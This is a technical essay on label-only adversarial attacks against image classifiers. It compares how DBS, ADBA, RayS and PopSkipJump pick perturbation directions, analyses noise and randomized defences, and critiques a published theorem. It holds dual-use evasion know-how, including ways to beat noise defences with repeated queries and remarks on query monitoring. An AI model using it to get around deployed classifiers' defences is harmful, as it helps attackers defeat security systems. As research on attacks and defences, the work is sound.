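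Suppose direction P fools the model at magnitudes from 0.05 to 0.11 and again from 0.30 upward, while direction Q fools it from 0.15 upward. P's boundary distance is a third of Q's, so P is the better direction. DBS tests both at 0.5, where both succeed, and then at 0.25, where only Q does, so it drops P after four queries.

The other methods also choose Q. ADBA separates the pair at 0.25 too. Two full boundary searches return 0.30 for P and 0.15 for Q, so measuring both directions exactly doesn't help. If RayS tests Q first, P fails its check at 0.15. If it tests P first, it records a distance of 0.30 for P and then replaces P with Q. With a perturbation limit of 0.08, every method chooses a direction whose measured distance is over the limit, although a single query on P at 0.08 would have finished the attack.

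Clipping can create such gaps even when the boundary is flat. Suppose an image has two entries, 0.9 and 0.2, the boundary has normal w = (3, −1), and w·x + b starts at −0.15. The model misclassifies the image when this value is positive. If the attacker raises both entries together, the value reaches zero at a magnitude of 0.075. At 0.1 the first entry reaches its maximum of 1, but the second keeps rising, which lowers the value. The value returns to zero at 0.15, and the attack fails at every larger magnitude. A bisection that starts at 0.5 would find no success.

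A direction with the right sign at every entry can't produce this kind of gap on a flat boundary, because no entry moves the image away from the boundary. But the directions attackers work with usually have many wrong signs.

Gaps seem to be common in targeted attacks, which would explain why RayS missed so many working directions on CIFAR-10. The other two datasets show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, Yuan and colleagues scanned 200 magnitudes per direction and found that 38% of RayS's sets contained a direction that reached the target class, yet in real attacks RayS found one for only 13.5% of images. On ImageNet, the figures were 6% and zero.

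The scan takes 200 queries per direction, compared with ten for a bisection, so a budget of 5,000 queries would cover only 25 directions. It can also miss a stretch of target labels narrower than the spacing between tests, which is about 0.005.

An attacker who only needs to meet the perturbation limit can scan a much shorter range. With a limit of 0.05, ten tests at the same spacing cover every allowed magnitude, which is about as many tests as one boundary search takes. This scan finds P in the example, but it can't rank directions that all become adversarial only beyond the limit, which is usual early in an attack.

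### One false answer

The methods so far also assume that the model always gives the same label for the same image. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) note in *PopSkipJump* that the label might vary because of measurement errors, a service that switches between models, or a defence that deliberately adds randomness.

Suppose each answer has an independent 5% chance of being reversed. In the DBS example, A succeeds alongside at least one other candidate in four rounds, at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.09375. A false failure in any of these rounds normally removes A permanently. The chance that all four of A's answers are correct is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

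False successes lower A's chances further. At 0.0625 every candidate truly fails, and if B or C appears to succeed there, DBS drops A. Across all outcomes, DBS chooses A about 75% of the time. Starting at 0.125 instead of 0.5 removes two of the four rounds in which DBS can wrongly drop A, so the early rounds that every candidate passes add risk as well as waste queries.

The kind of noise also affects which errors occur. If a faulty service replaces the label with a random one from 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack still produces false successes when the correct label is replaced, but almost no false failures, because a wrong label is usually replaced by another wrong one. A targeted attack produces false failures but few false successes, because a random label is rarely the target.

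Pairwise comparison is less fragile when its tests are well placed. Let ν be the share of reversed answers, and suppose each test truly separates the pair half the time, as in the calculation that gave ADBA-md four queries. A comparison then has an even chance of ending in each round, whatever ν is. The chance that a round produces the wrong winner is

½·ν² + ½·ν(1 − ν) = ν/2

The first term covers tests that truly separate the two directions, and the second covers the remaining tests. Dividing by the chance that the comparison ends shows that a share ν of comparisons, 5% here, give the wrong winner. Each extra round that both directions should pass adds nearly five percentage points to that share.

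A false success does more lasting damage in ADBA and RayS, because r_best never rises. If ADBA wrongly records that a direction works at 0.04, later candidates must also succeed at 0.04 to replace it, and few may do so. If 0.04 is within the perturbation limit, the attack stops and returns an image that the model usually classifies correctly. Querying the final image again would reveal the error, but by then the attacker may have discarded better directions.

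### Repeating queries

The simplest remedy is to query each image three times and take the majority answer. This cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7% and raises A's chance of getting through all four rounds without a false failure from 81% to 97%. It also triples the number of queries, from 19 to 57.

An attacker could get most of the benefit of repetition with fewer queries by repeating only those whose answers would eliminate a direction. In the example, DBS drops D, C and B once each, so requiring a second failure before each drop adds three queries when all the answers are correct. In each round where a false failure would eliminate A, the second query reduces the chance of wrongly dropping it from 5% to 0.25%. The attacker would also want to repeat the query when only one direction succeeds, because B could eliminate A that way at 0.0625. The published DBS algorithm has neither check.

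Repeating a query helps only if the errors are independent. A service that stores its answers, or derives its random noise from the image, would return the same error each time. Identical images are also the easiest pattern for a query-monitoring defence to detect.

Repeating queries is much less effective near the boundary. Some models choose their label at random according to their confidence, so an image near the boundary gets each of two labels about half the time. If a direction succeeds in 55% of queries, a majority of three is right only 57% of the time, and the attacker needs about 270 queries to be 95% sure. Comparing two close candidates requires magnitudes in this region.

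### Bisection that allows for errors

PopSkipJump adapts HSJA, which estimates the boundary's normal from a batch of queries, to models whose answers vary randomly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replace HSJA's bisection with a search that treats each answer as uncertain evidence. They assume that the chance of seeing the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with three unknowns: the curve's centre, its steepness, and how often answers are wrong regardless of position.

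The attacker starts with every combination of these values equally likely, queries the point expected to be most informative about them, and updates the probabilities. A wrong answer shifts the estimate, but later answers can correct it. The attacker stops searching when ten more queries would save at most ten queries in the next batch.

The next table shows results on MNIST. Distances are median Euclidean distances divided by the square root of the number of entries. The figures in brackets are query counts relative to PopSkipJump's at the same noise level.

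| Answers changed | PopSkipJump | HSJA | HSJA, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 (0.90) | 0.005 (2.70) |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 (0.74) | 0.007 (2.35) |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 (0.73) | 0.013 (2.27) |

At 5% noise, PopSkipJump used about a third more queries than plain HSJA and kept its original accuracy. Voting came close to that accuracy with more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, but it fell short at 10% noise. When the model sampled its labels at random according to its confidence, HSJA with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match PopSkipJump.

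Bisection is the part of HSJA most vulnerable to noise. At 5% noise, a ten-query bisection has a 40% chance of containing at least one false answer, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that a single one can leave the attacker far from the boundary. The batch of queries that follows is much less sensitive to noise. By their formula, false answers shrink the useful signal by a factor of 1 − 2ν, where ν is the noise rate, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many patterns, which is 23% more at 5% noise and 56% more at 10%. Averaging therefore has an advantage over selection on a noisy model, because one false answer among 200 barely changes a sum.

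Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use their search to locate the boundary on one line, but an attacker could also use it to choose among several directions, by running it on each and stopping once one very likely had the closest boundary. This would not solve the problem of P and Q, because the search assumes an S-shaped curve, which crosses from one label to the other only once.

### Defences that add noise on purpose

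Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding even a little noise to the input can neutralise most query-based attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed why in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to each query, and its strength depends on α, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the change the attacker is testing. For attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (α + 0.71)², so noise as large as the attacker's change (α = 1) raises the bound about sixfold.

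The attacker can respond by testing larger changes, but these give a less accurate gradient estimate. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that raising the size of the change from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES, a score-based attack, from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can add only so much noise, because more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging repeated queries does little to evade their defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested other random defences, which drop parts of the network, add noise to the input, or crop and resize it, and concluded that they give almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. These conclusions are partly compatible, because Qin and colleagues mainly analyse score-based attacks with limited queries, while PopSkipJump, the label-only attack from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues,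 recovers its accuracy by making more queries, sometimes a million at high noise levels. A service that can cut off an attacker after a few thousand queries still gets some protection from the noise.

Small input noise should have little effect on a choice between clearly different directions. If the boundary is flat, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry moves the image toward or away from it by a random amount with the same standard deviation. Every direction's apparent boundary distance then varies by a fraction σ/R, where R is the shortest distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.01 and R = 0.84, the median Euclidean distance HSJA reached on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, the variation is about 1.2%. A's apparent distance would mostly stay between 0.068 and 0.072, far below B's 0.09. Attacks that estimate slopes compare directions whose distances are much closer together,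 and the effect of the same noise can be larger than those differences.

A recent test is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack with DBS on a ResNet-18 protected by Qin and colleagues' defence. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 29 queries and a median of 16. Against a second random defence, the mean was 20 and the median was the same. However, the perturbations were large, with Euclidean lengths of about 28 and 29. On a 224-by-224 image, a sign direction of length 28 changes every entry by 0.072, well above the usual limit of 0.05. DPAttack's starting directions already averaged 28.9 on ResNet-50, so the attacks probably needed little or no refinement. The test shows that DBS can find a working direction despite noise, but it doesn't measure how often DBS finds the best one.

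Defenders can also add the noise to the model's hidden features, the intermediate values it computes. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this also hinders label-only attacks and has minimal impact on accuracy. Noise added there need not act like a small shift of the image, so the 1.2% estimate does not apply.

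### The nearest direction may be harder to improve

Even a correct comparison only identifies the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary now. Suppose the boundary is flat with normal w = (4, 3, 2, 1), and a direction d reaches it at distance 0.6/(w·d). Direction S, with signs (+, +, −, +), reaches the boundary at 0.100, and direction T, with signs (+, +, −, −), reaches it at 0.150, so every selection method picks S.

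Suppose the attacker now flips the second half of each direction, as RayS would. S improves to 0.075 and T to 0.060, the best possible distance. The flip corrects both of T's wrong signs because they are in the same block. It also corrects S's only wrong sign, but makes the neighbouring sign wrong. Later flips of single entries would bring S to 0.060 too, so on a flat boundary choosing S wastes queries but doesn't rule out the best result. On a curved boundary, S and T could end at different local optima.

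A similar reversal appeared when Liu and colleagues ran ADBA's fixed-block search from BiLiSearch's choice and from the all +1 direction. They also tried other starting directions, again with 500 queries. The starting distances below come from ResNet-50, and the success rates come from two other models.

| Starting direction | Average starting distance | Success, ViT-B-32 | Success, adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
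|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based | 0.078 | 75.5% | 28.5% |
| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 75.5% | 35.0% |
| Alternating strips | 0.108 | 63.5% | 27.5% |
| Random image | 0.362 | 76.5% | 36.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| All +1 | 0.518 | 75.5% | 45.0% |

The all +1 direction starts farthest away but does best on the adversarially trained model. It beats the frequency-based direction by 33 images out of 200, too large a gap to attribute to chance. The directions might rank differently by distance on that model, but a change large enough to explain the result seems unlikely.

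DPAttack's own search follows the pattern of the starting direction. With that search, the frequency-based start did best on ViT-B-32 and Gaussian noise did worst, at 70.5%. Starting distance is therefore a better guide when the later search suits the candidates. An attacker who is unsure whether it does could refine the best two candidates for a few dozen queries each before choosing, though that uses a large part of a small query budget.

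### How selection errors add up in Theorem 2

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of how a series of greedy choices can still lead to a good direction. In Theorem 2, they compare the final direction d with the sign of the gradient of the loss L. The theorem applies to the block-flipping version of RayS, not to DPAttack itself.

They define a block's influence as the sum of the absolute gradient values in it. At each level l of the search, the selection error η_l is the amount by which the influence of the blocks RayS chose falls short of that of the most influential block. The theorem can be written as

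sgn(∇L)·d ≥ ( ‖∇L‖₁ − Σ η_l ) / G_max

The left side is the number of entries with the correct sign minus the number with the wrong sign. On the right, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values, and G_max is an upper limit on each of them.

For a gradient of (−4, −3, 2, −1), the absolute values sum to 10 and the largest is 4. With no selection errors, the left side must be at least 2.5. It can only be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, so it must be 4, which means all four signs are right. If the errors add up to 3, the bound falls to 1.75, which allows one wrong sign. If they add up to 10, the bound falls to 0, and we can be sure only that at least half the signs are right.

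If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, as Liu and colleagues' plot suggests, the largest of a real image's 150,528 gradient values is nearly six times the average in magnitude. Even without errors, the theorem then guarantees only that about 59% of the signs are right. That may be enough for an attack, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that recovering the signs of the top 20–30% of gradient values gives success rates above 70%.

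### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem is useful only if the selection errors are small, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than prove. A 224-by-224 colour image has 18 levels of blocks. If the error at each level averages one eighteenth of the gradient's total, or 5.6%, the bound drops to zero.

One reason to expect large errors is that influence ignores signs, but the effect of flipping a block depends on them. Suppose one block has gradient values of 4 and −4, another has 1 and 1, and the current direction is −1 throughout. Flipping the first block does nothing because its two effects cancel, while flipping the second helps. RayS correctly chooses the second, but the first has an influence of 8 and the second has 2, so the selection error is 6.

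The proof doesn't address this case. Liu and colleagues show that the change in loss cannot exceed a multiple of the block's influence, but then treat the change as if it always rose with influence, which an upper limit doesn't establish. They also assume that the selected entries end up with the gradient's sign, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that such cancellation is common. Among the largest 2% of gradient values, runs of the same sign averaged about one entry long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers, so a block containing several of these entries will often have opposing signs, even at the finest levels of the search. Liu and colleagues use this finding to explain why RayS is slow, but it also undermines the assumption that RayS's selection errors are small.

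The argument also assumes that the boundary is locally flat. Liu and colleagues use this assumption to link boundary distance to loss. The more the loss rises over a small fixed step along a direction, the closer the boundary is in that direction. However, their lemma uses the loss at the boundary instead of the loss after the fixed step. With two competing classes, the loss at the boundary is the same in every direction, so the lemma as written would make all boundary distances equal. The proof uses the fixed step, and the link holds in that case.

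The assumption of flatness may be least accurate for the directions that selection favours. Liu and colleagues estimated curvature from the second derivatives of the loss at each starting point on ResNet-50. The curvature averaged about 68,500 for the frequency-based directions, which were closest to the boundary, compared with about 58,200 for RayS's start and 39,400 for ADBA's. They regard the higher curvature as an advantage because the distance falls faster during refinement. But it may also make gradient signs measured at one point go out of date quickly as the attacker moves.
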